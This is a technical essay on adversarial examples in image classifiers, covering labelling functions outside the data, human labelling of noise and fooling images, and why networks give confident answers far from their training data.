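Petersen and Zech construct such a classifier using only straight boundaries. Let u be a vector of length 1 in d-dimensional space, and let the true class of x be the sign of u·x. The data are uniform on the line segment from −u to u, excluding the origin. Each data point is λu for some nonzero λ between −1 and 1, so its class is the sign of λ.

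To tilt the boundary, let v be a unit vector perpendicular to u, let α be between 0 and 1, and let w = αu + √(1 − α²)·v. (The textbook has 1 − α in place of the square root, which does not give w the intended length of 1. The correction does not affect the argument.) The classifier h outputs the sign of w·x. On a data point, w·(λu) = αλ, which has the same sign as λ, so h classifies all the data correctly and is a Bayes classifier.

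The distance from λu to the true boundary is |λ|, but the distance to the classifier's boundary is only α|λ|. An adversary moves x = λu straight towards the classifier's boundary and slightly past it, by a small distance ε. For positive λ, the result is x′ = x − (αλ + ε)w. Then:

- w·x′ = αλ − (αλ + ε) = −ε, so the classifier now answers −1;
- u·x′ = λ − α(αλ + ε) = (1 − α²)λ − αε, which is positive when ε is small, so the true class is still 1.

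In two dimensions with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and α = 0.1, the point (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the true boundary and 0.05 from the classifier's. With ε = 0.01, the adversary moves it by 0.06 to about (0.494, −0.060), where the classifier is wrong. Every data point has an adversarial example within a distance barely above 0.1, and with α = 0.001 the distance would be barely above 0.001. The error is 0 in both cases. The classifier h is right everywhere on the line through the data, so all these adversarial examples lie off that line.

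The construction depends entirely on the value of g at points such as (0.494, −0.060). If the tilted boundary had been the true one, the data would have been identical, and the tilted classifier would have been right at that point too. Tilting the boundary plays the same role as choosing between the first and second bit in the two-target lemma.

### How many directions lead off the data

A line of data has one perpendicular direction in two dimensions and d − 1 independent ones in d dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that having so many directions away from the data is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. They model the data of each class as a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space, and call d − k the codimension.

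An adversary who can start anywhere on the manifold and move up to ε can reach every input in a tube of radius ε around it. The tube has the full dimension d, however low the manifold's dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give every point in a tube the class of the manifold that the tube surrounds, and take ε small enough that tubes of different classes do not overlap. A robust classifier must be right throughout the tube, although the data come only from the manifold.

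Adversarial training tries to cover the tube by training on balls around the data points. They prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube's volume inside these balls tends to zero as the codimension grows. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, their bound implies that the balls fill at most a fraction π/d of the tube, or about 0.1% when d = 3,072. For a flat 20-dimensional piece in the same space, the bound is about 10⁻²⁰.

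A nearest-neighbour rule can still classify the tube correctly from a modest sample, because it extends each training label far in the directions perpendicular to the data. So the volume bound limits methods whose only guarantee is correctness inside the balls. It does not determine what a network does in the rest of the tube.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested networks on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. They then measured how often the perturbations pointed away from the circles. In codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 11% of random directions. In codimension 10, 97% were. They report 93% for codimension 500, but this is weak evidence, because over 99.9% of random directions in that space are within 10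 degrees of perpendicular to a circle.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists other work with similar findings and notes that these experiments used synthetic data and small image datasets. For CIFAR-10, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that the natural images of one class have about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method, so their codimension is over 3,050. By one of the same measures, the images that a standard network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence have about 3,060 dimensions. The network's classes therefore extend in nearly all the directions for which the data provide no labels.

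### Off-support and meaningless are different properties

If only inputs in the support have labels, static and blank frames need no class, but the classifier's mistake on the attacked panda photograph no longer counts as an error, because the noisy photograph is outside the support too.

Every Bayes classifier also becomes robust by definition. A Bayes classifier returns the most probable class, which on the support is the correct class, so its on-support risk is 0 at any budget, leaving aside exceptions of probability zero. The tilted classifier with α = 0.001 counts as robust in this sense, although tiny perturbations change its output at every data point.

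On-support risk is still informative about real networks, since they make mistakes on the support. But it measures a different weakness from vulnerability to off-support examples. In their appendix, Stutz and colleagues leave to future work a definition that covers both kinds of example.

A total labelling function with only the real classes can label the noisy panda as a panda, but it must also label static as a panda or a wombat. Petersen and Zech's g can label the noisy panda as a panda and assign static to neither class, because it separates whether the distribution produces an input from whether the input shows an instance of a class.

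g specifies values at perturbed photographs and where the nonrelevant class begins, but the data determine neither. If one fades a photograph of a panda into static in a thousand small steps, g must change from 1 to 0 at some step. The network's wrong answers can count as adversarial errors only before that step. Petersen and Zech appeal to human classification, which can identify the step only if people agree on where it is.

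### Does sensor noise put every image in the support?

Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel. If the noise can take any value, however rarely, then every image has some positive probability of being an extremely noisy photograph of a panda. No input would then lie outside the distribution's support, and the probability of each class would be defined for every image, including static.

This is a reasonable way to label slightly perturbed photographs. An image very close to a panda photograph is far more likely to be a noisy picture of that panda than of a wombat. The labels make much less sense for inputs far from any photograph. Suppose every input starts at −1.5 for class 0 or at 1.5 for class 1, with equal probability, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the input 0.1, the density of class 1 is about 10⁻⁴³ of its peak, so nobody will ever see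 such an input. Yet the odds are about 10¹³ to 1 in favour of class 1, because 0.1 is 14 standard deviations from 1.5 and 16 from −1.5.

If the sensor used for class 0 is twice as noisy, the same input is only 8 standard deviations from −1.5, and the odds become about 10²⁸ to 1 in favour of class 0. The correct class of 0.1 has changed only because the sensor is different. A label obtained this way for static would likewise depend on the extreme tails of the noise, which no one could estimate from a realistic sample.

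A learner can still fail when the distribution gives every string positive probability, as it does in Gourdeau and colleagues' proof of their general theorem. They take two functions from a nontrivial class and find a string z on which the functions agree but flipping a single bit makes them disagree. Under their distribution, each bit that matters to either function matches z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny, and the other bits are fair coin flips.

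With 100 relevant bits and η equal to one in a billion, there is about a 90% chance that every string in a sample of a million matches z on all the relevant bits. The learner then cannot tell the two functions apart, but an adversary can make them disagree by flipping one bit of any of those strings. Unlike in the two-target lemma, a large enough sample would separate them, but in the theorem, η shrinks so fast with n that no polynomial number of examples is enough.

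Perfect robustness is also harder to achieve when every string has positive probability. If a classifier is wrong about one string, every string within the adversary's budget of it is vulnerable, so the error-region risk is at least the probability of that ball of strings. The risk can therefore fall below the probability of the least likely ball only if the classifier is right about every string. For noisy photographs, that would include every possible image of static.

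### A covered lens

A camera with its lens cap on produces blank frames, and a broken one may produce static. These inputs are meaningless, but they are in the support of the distribution of images the camera produces in use. Restricting labels to the support would therefore still label some meaningless inputs, and it would also exclude some meaningful ones.

The objection is right, but it depends on which distribution is meant. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 would have rejected a blank frame, so it should be outside the support of the distribution behind that dataset. But a classifier on a real camera may receive thousands of blank frames. Petersen and Zech's data distribution gives the inputs it produces only the labels −1 or 1, so it would need a third label to describe this camera properly.

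Even without a third label, the data can determine a class for a blank frame. Suppose a zoo labels each picture by the enclosure its camera is in, and nine out of ten blank frames come from the panda enclosure. The probability of "panda" given a blank frame is then 0.9, so a Bayes classifier labels the frame "panda" even though it shows no animal.

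## Whether people can label every image

Petersen and Zech let human judgment decide the class of an image outside the data, and Wang and colleagues treat a group of annotators as the oracle for images. Both assume that people can label images no camera has produced. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tested much the same assumption in 1992, when they had people guide an algorithm that generates its own images.

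### Looking for the edge between a 5 and a 7

The algorithm learns by membership queries, so it chooses which images to ask about. Suppose it has an image a of a 5 and an image b of a 7. Every point on the line between them, (1 − λ)a + λb with λ between 0 and 1, is also an image. At λ = 1/2, each pixel is the average of the two originals. The algorithm asks for the class there, and if the answer is 5, it asks again at λ = 3/4. Each answer halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten answers locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. In n dimensions, n points in general position determine a flat boundary, so enough searches along different lines give the whole classifier.

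The method works when the oracle is a machine. In earlier tests, Baum and Lang used an artificial neural network as the target, which could label any point the learner chose. Query learning worked well on the larger problems, where ordinary training got stuck after 150 hours of computing, having fit only 90% of the training data.

For handwritten digits, the oracle had to be a person. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes Baum and Lang's description of the procedure. Baum and Lang expected people to make many errors if they had to type a label for each image in a rapid series, so they had the subject move through the input space with a mouse and click on an image that "seemed to lie right at the edge of recognizability".

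The resulting classifiers performed poorly. Three standard methods did better, but they learned from additional labelled digits. A rule that used no human answers also did significantly better. It put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse than the human-guided method. Baum and Lang concluded that finding the boundary pattern was beyond human competence.

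*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the usual summary, that many of the learner's query images were awkward for people to label because they contained "no recognizable symbols", only hybrid characters with no natural meaning. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that people "gave very inconsistent responses" about a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. But in the procedure Bary quotes, nobody typed a label for an image the algorithm had chosen. The subjects searched for a boundary themselves, which is a stranger task than naming a picture. Bary objects that many researchers took the result as evidence against membership queries in general, although other kinds of question would have suited people better and the algorithm made no use of additional labelled examples.

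The poor results may have another cause. On the line between a 5 and a 7, the images may stop looking like a 5 at one point and start looking like a 7 at another. A subject who clicks on the first point in one search and the second in the next could judge every image consistently and still give the algorithm contradictory boundaries. The algorithm assumes a single boundary because it assumes that every image on the line is one digit or the other.

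### Oracles that may say "I don't know"

Theorists responded by allowing the oracle to decline. Angluin and colleagues describe a model that Dana Angluin and Donna Slonim proposed in 1994. The first time the learner asks about an input, an independent coin flip determines whether the oracle returns the correct class or "I don't know", and the oracle gives the same reply if asked again. The model is convenient to analyse, but its refusals don't depend on what the input looks like, whereas people decline to label a blurred image because it is blurred.

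In Angluin and colleagues' model, an adversary chooses which strings get the answer "I don't know". The learner's running time may grow with L, the number of those strings plus their total length. The final classifier can give any answer on them, because if a person could not classify a blurred image, "it does not matter" how the classifier does. This is reasonable when there are few such strings. But almost all possible CIFAR images look like static, so L would be too large for a running time that grows with it to be useful.

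They also consider an oracle that gives wrong answers instead of declining. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently with this oracle and equivalence queries (which ask whether a proposed function is exactly right) can also be learned when the oracle declines instead. They left the converse open. Learning from people who admit that they cannot tell is therefore no harder than learning from people who guess.

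In both models, the true function still has a value at every input, and "I don't know" means only that the oracle does not give it. The model closest to a labelling function with gaps is the "consistently ignorant teacher" of Frazier and colleagues (1994), which Angluin and colleagues also describe. The learner must reproduce all three of the teacher's answers: positive, negative and "I don't know". The teacher may not answer "I don't know" for an input whose class follows from its other answers. Such a teacher can be represented as a set of ordinary functions, with "I don't know" wherever they disagree. For inputs on a line, for example, two functions that switch from 0 to 1 at −0.5 and at 0.5 make a teacher that answers "I don't know" between those points. A short description can therefore cover a very large region of "I don't know" answers. However, each function in the set still gives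 every input a class, so the third answer represents disagreement about which class is right, which fits a blur between two digits better than a blank frame.

Sometimes the oracle declines to label an input because nobody has decided what the class includes. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a person sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" who comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. She abstains at first, but after several similar pages she decides, and from then on she labels them all the same way. Huang and colleagues assume that each new query from the undecided region has probability β of triggering the decision. With a single such region, their bound on the number of queries includes an extra term of (3/β) ln(4/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 131 queries.

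The jersey page had no correct answer until she extended the definition of "basketball". Someone could decide how to label a toy truck in CIFAR-10 in the same way, but nobody is likely to do so for which digit a frame of static shows.

### Keeping the questions close to the data

Another remedy is to stop the learner from asking about strange inputs. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed this in 2012, in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*. Inputs are bit strings, and an r-local query differs from some training example in at most r bits. Their motivating example is a learner that invents medical records. A doctor might find a record made up from scratch to be gibberish, but could probably make sense of a real record with a few entries changed.

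Even 1-local queries can be powerful. To learn a parity function on n bits, the learner takes one labelled string and flips each bit in turn. The class changes exactly when the function counts that bit, so n queries reveal the whole function.

For richer classes of functions, Awasthi and colleagues assume that the data distribution is "locally smooth", meaning that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. A series of single flips connects any two strings, so every string has positive probability. Photographs are not distributed this way. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016), an article based on Bary's thesis, drops the assumption and gets mostly negative results. For several standard classes, including finite automata, even queries that change up to n⁰·⁹⁹ of the n bits do not help, because one could convert any efficient learner that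 uses them into an efficient learner that uses none. These queries are barely local, since n⁰·⁹⁹ is about 9,100 when n is 10,000.

These results concern ordinary error. Robust learning has a different aim, and there the learner lacks labels for inputs near the data, as the two-dictator problem showed.

Whether people find local queries easier is a separate question, and Bary writes only that such examples will "hopefully" not look artificial. In an experiment on tweet sentiment, Bary asked people for more than the label, in a way that resembled 1-local queries, and got better results from fewer examples. This is encouraging for text, but it provides little evidence about how far one can alter a picture before people stop recognising it.

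### Guessing what a machine sees in nonsense

Psychologists have since shown people images much stranger than Baum and Lang's hybrids. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) used "fooling" images, which are meaningless patterns that a neural network confidently classifies as familiar objects. They told subjects that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label.

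In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob, 91% of the subjects still agreed with the machine more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone then offered all 48 labels at once. In one version they dropped the story about the machine and asked "What is this?", adding "If you had to pick a label for it, what would you pick?" There, 90% of the subjects agreed with the machine more often than chance.

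That 90% is easy to misread, as *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the machine once on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance. The count also included half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on at least half of the images.

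Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

| Zhou and Firestone's task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 29% | 12.5% |

Agreement is still well above chance, so people are responding to something in the images. A few of the images are recognizable, such as the one the machine labelled a chain-link fence, which looks like one. For most of the rest, people's answers were spread widely over the 48 labels, and the machine's label ranked ninth or tenth on average.

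Dujmović and colleagues tested what people were responding to by taking ten of the images and changing the wrong answers offered alongside the machine's label. When the three wrong answers were drawn at random from the other labels, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. When the wrong answers also fitted the image's visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that the machine labelled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

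The images were the same in both conditions, so the fall must come from the change in the alternative labels. Nearly everyone would presumably still call a photograph of a volcano a volcano if "table lamp" were on the list. With images like the orange curve, people seem to have ruled out the labels that fitted worst and guessed among the rest.

A forced choice cannot show that an image has a correct class, because people are only choosing which available label fits best, and one nearly always does. A golden blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel, and a thousand people who said so would be right about the comparison, but that would not make the blob a bagel. These experiments did not offer "none of these" as an answer, so we cannot tell from them how many people would have chosen it.

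Experiments with static images gave mixed results. Many of the eight static images in Zhou and Firestone's experiment have a small "object" near the centre, visible on close inspection, so they were not quite pure noise. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until a network classified them confidently. People asked to pick which of three such images matched a category did no better than chance, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance.

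### Seeing an S that is not there

People sometimes find something in noise even without a forced choice. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers unstructured white noise. In one experiment the observers firmly believed they saw the letter S, and in another they saw a smile on a face.

Their answers were not random either. Gosselin and Schyns used reverse correlation, which in its simplest form averages the noise images that got a "yes" and subtracts the average of those that got a "no". If the answers were unrelated to the pixels, the result would just be more noise, but Gosselin and Schyns could reconstruct from the answers what the observers were looking for. By chance, some patches of noise resemble an S slightly more than others, and observers tended to see an S in those.

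People's answers can depend reliably on an image without showing that the image has a real label. These observers' answers were consistent in this way to some extent, but they were wrong, because the experimenters had generated the noise and knew that it contained no letter.

### People looking at attacked images

The oracle assumption is better supported for attacked images that began as recognisable pictures. Zhou and Firestone also tested 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, in some cases by changing as many as 14% of the pixels. The researchers who devised the attack had found that people still read such digits as the original ones. Zhou and Firestone therefore told people to set aside their own reading and asked which *other* digit the machine had chosen. People matched the machine's answer slightly more often than chance, with average agreement of 16% against 11%.

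Attacks have some effect on people's answers when the images are shown very briefly. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw attacked photographs for about 70 milliseconds. Their accuracy fell by less than 10%, whereas networks misclassified the same kind of image with high confidence. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people. A small shift in people's answers does not normally change what the picture shows, so most of these images keep their class. The exceptions are attacks like the one mentioned earlier, in which observers came to see a house as a road.

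### Five ways for a label to fail

A person who cannot give an image one of the listed classes may be in any of five situations:

- The image shows nothing, as a blank frame does.
- The image is noise. It has no object either, but it has enough accidental structure for people to find one.
- The image clearly shows something that is not on the list, such as a dog when the classes are "stop sign" and "cup".
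- The image shows several listed objects, like the pictures that the CIFAR-10 labellers had to reject.
- The image is ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 3 or an 8.

"I don't know" is an honest answer only in the last of these cases. Someone looking at a dog or a blank frame knows what is there, but the list of classes has no label for it.

Defenders of the total labelling function can reply that a label need not be a single class. The oracle can instead return a probability for each class, perhaps the share of people who choose it. If 60% of people read a scrawl as a 3 and 40% as an 8, those two numbers describe it better than either digit would. A classifier then incurs a loss of 0.4 for answering "3" and 0.6 for answering "8", and robust risk is defined by the largest loss the attacker can cause within the ball. This is a good answer for ambiguous images, especially when there is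 a hidden fact about which digit the writer wrote, because the probabilities then express our uncertainty about that fact.

It works less well for the other four. Suppose the only classes are 5 and 7, and people with no reason to prefer either choose each half of the time. The middle column below gives the resulting probabilities. The last column applies if people instead answer two separate questions, "Is there a 5?" and "Is there a 7?"

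| Image | Forced choice, 5 / 7 | Share saying yes to 5 / to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A scrawl that could be either | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| A 5 beside a 7 | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| A letter K | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| A blank frame | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |

Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 makes the four images look identical. It also leads to odd penalties. With ten classes and guesses spread evenly across them, any answer to a blank frame receives a penalty of 0.9, so a classifier is penalized more for labelling a blank frame than for misreading the scrawl.

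The share of people who choose a label depends on the alternatives offered as well as on the image. In Dujmović and colleagues' experiment with ten images, the average share choosing the machine's label was 21 percentage points lower when the alternatives also fitted the visible features. Zhou and Firestone suggest treating all their subjects' answers as votes and passing them through a softmax, the function that networks use to turn scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. They note that this could give people "high confidence" in nonsense images too. But that confidence depends on whether the scores are numbers of votes or fractions of the vote. If 58 of 200 people choose one of eight labels and the others divide evenly among the remaining seven, the softmax gives the leading label a probability of practically 100%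 using numbers of votes, but about 15% using fractions.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class works much better. The answers distinguish an ambiguous image from one with two objects and from one with none, and a classifier doesn't need to distinguish a K from a blank frame if neither is one of its classes. Noise may still cause trouble, given how readily Gosselin and Schyns's observers said yes. But allowing an oracle to answer no for every class abandons the claim that every input belongs to one, and in effect adds Petersen and Zech's nonrelevant class.

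People could probably use that class well for a blank frame or a sharp picture of a dog. The images in between are harder, such as those of the panda fading into static over a thousand steps. To label them, a person would have to find the point where the panda stops being recognisable, much as Baum and Lang's subjects tried to do using a computer mouse.

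## What trained networks answer on blank and noise images

A standard image classifier always outputs a class, even for the panda image halfway through its fade into static, where a person could decline to name an animal. The classifier's last step divides a total probability of 1 among the classes on its list, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

### Why a softmax always has an answer

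For an input x, the network computes a score f_k(x) for each of its K classes, and the softmax gives class k the probability

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

With ten classes, at least one softmax probability must be 0.1 or more. Researchers call the largest probability the network's confidence. The closest a softmax can come to "none of these" is to assign 0.1 to every class.

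The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. If "cat" scores 12 and the other nine classes each score 7, the probability of "cat" is about 94%. It is still about 94% if "cat" scores −8 and the others −13, even if scores that low meant that the image resembled none of the classes.

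In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues discuss meaningless inputs, which they call "rubbish class" examples. They want a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class to give values near zero for all classes on these inputs, and a softmax network to give all classes nearly equal probabilities.

### Fooling images and rubbish classes

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that trained networks can assign static to a class with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps a mutant whenever it raises the network's confidence in some class. When they mutated individual pixels, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce static that a classifier of handwritten digits assigned to a particular digit with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs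 in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had images above 99%.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a second method, which evolves patterns with symmetry and repetition. The network's median confidence on ImageNet classes reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Zhou and Firestone's subjects later guessed how networks had labelled images of this kind. Many of these images contain some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network needs only the features that separate one class from the others, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region occupied by that class's training examples.

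"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also reports an attempt to fix the problem by adding a "fooling images" class and retraining. For digits, 15 rounds of this did not help, because the evolutionary algorithm kept finding new images that the latest network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style rather than whether an image is meaningless.

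Goodfellow and colleagues considered evolving images to fool networks "overkill". They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with a softmax, digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
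| Same network with separate yes-or-no outputs, digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with a softmax, digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 0% | – |
| Deep network with a softmax, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

With separate outputs, the network's scores no longer had to add up to 1, but it still classified most of the noise images as digits, so the softmax is only part of the problem. The errors were also spread unevenly across the classes. On CIFAR-10, half of them were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck".

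However, this noise was not a valid picture. Goodfellow and colleagues drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the values fell outside the MNIST pixel range of 0 to 1. The out-of-range values matter because they argue that models built from linear parts give more extreme predictions the farther an input lies from the training data.

### Confidence far from the data

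Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned that argument into a theorem. A ReLU network combines linear maps with the function max{0, t}, so it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score has the form f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a fixed vector and a_k a fixed number.

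Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, class k leads class j by

α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j).

One class has the largest v_k·x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k in a region, a condition that a trained network would almost always meet.

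Suppose, for example, that at α = 1 the ray is already in its final region, the constants a_k are equal, and one of ten classes leads the others by 0.5. The network's confidence is then 15%. At α = 10 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 94%, and at α = 20 the confidence is 99.96%. Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common way to make networks less confident, only raises the α needed to reach a given confidence.

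The theorem depends on the architecture. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between x and stored examples, and these scores approach zero as x moves far from all of them. Hein and colleagues prove that the network's confidence then approaches 1/K, which is consistent with the 0% error rate in the table. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding a suitable extra class can also limit the confidence of ReLU networks far from the training data.

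It also does not explain why networks misclassify slightly altered photographs, which lie close to the data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed linearity as the cause of these errors too, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

The theorem's main limit is that it does not apply directly to valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues found that uniform noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 8.1 for their standard CIFAR-10 network to reach 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, which at a factor of 8.1 turns about two-thirds of the pixels pure white. The network was over 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

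Less extreme noise had a similar effect. Hein and colleagues scrambled the pixels of photographs or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on these images was 0.83, compared with 0.95 on real test images. When an attacker could change each value of the noise by up to 0.3, average confidence rose to 1.00. So networks are often confident about meaningless inputs inside the valid range too, but the evidence for this is experimental.

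### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli examine how much of the space of valid images a network confidently assigns to one class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all valid images x with p(c | x) > 0.9.

Nobody can list such a set, so the researchers sample it by searching for images. Each search starts from uniform noise and changes the image in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class. It clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each step and stops once the confidence passes 0.9. The researchers then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

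The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary across directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' principal axes, the ratio equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Three equal variances give 3, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set, the second-nearest is hardly farther away than the nearest. If the set has dimension d, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for a surface and 1.035 for 20 dimensions. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so even with a million samples the results for networks are only lower bounds.

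The participation ratios differ enormously between networks and photographs:

| Network | Coordinates per image | Network's images of one class | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

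By the nearest-neighbour method, the standard CIFAR-10 network has at least 500 dimensions and natural images have about 20. (For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8.)

CLIP is trained to match images with descriptions, so it has no fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". This threshold is strict, since natural images typically reach about 0.3 with a vague description and white noise reaches about 0.25. They also tried the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of images that met the threshold for this text had practically the same dimension as the set for the bedroom text, and all the images looked like noise.

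They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable. Only the most robust networks produced any samples that looked like their class. These few samples, which included a horse, a dog and a deer, all came from the classes with the lowest dimensions.

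Salvatore and colleagues conclude that these huge regions cause adversarial examples. If the images a network confidently calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog must lie close to one of them. On this view, no network can be robust until its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

To support this, they calculate the distance from a random image to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, with its centre also chosen at random:

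E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two independent random values between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance between the random image and the ellipsoid. Across the other d directions combined, the image is typically √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

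For CIFAR-10, the expected squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, close to the 512 expected between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the paper reports about 50, although the formula gives about 11 for the chosen radii, which range from 6 to 30, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. In the real networks, the squared distance that the search travelled fell from about 600 for the lowest dimensions towards 0 for the highest.

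### Does the size of these regions explain adversarial examples?

The calculated distances are larger than those at which attacks work. On a scale where values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by 8 grey levels moves an image by at most 1.74 in the 2-norm, or a squared distance of about 3. Even an ellipsoid of full dimension is at a squared distance of 50. The term that depends on missing dimensions is already zero in that case, so only larger radii can bring the ellipsoid closer.

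"Dimension" is also misleading here. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so if it gives one image a confidence of 0.95, it gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 directions. Every non-empty perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 therefore has 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary sense, even in the most robust network. The participation ratio describes the spread of the samples, which depends on where the search begins.

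The standard network's participation ratio of 3,060 largely reflects the noise from which the search starts. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops after moving very little. If it started from photographs of cats, it would usually stop at once, because a standard network is often at least 95% confident about real photographs, and the ratio would be about 10. The ratio does show that images the network confidently classifies as cats lie near almost any noise image, but the short distances show the same thing, so the two measurements are not independent evidence.

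The confidence threshold of 0.9 also complicates comparisons between robust and standard networks. Robust networks usually have a confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7 on photographs they classify correctly, so a typical photograph of a cat lies outside a robust network's manifold for "cat". The search therefore has to go farther for robust networks than for standard ones. Some of the correlation with robustness may come from this difference in confidence.

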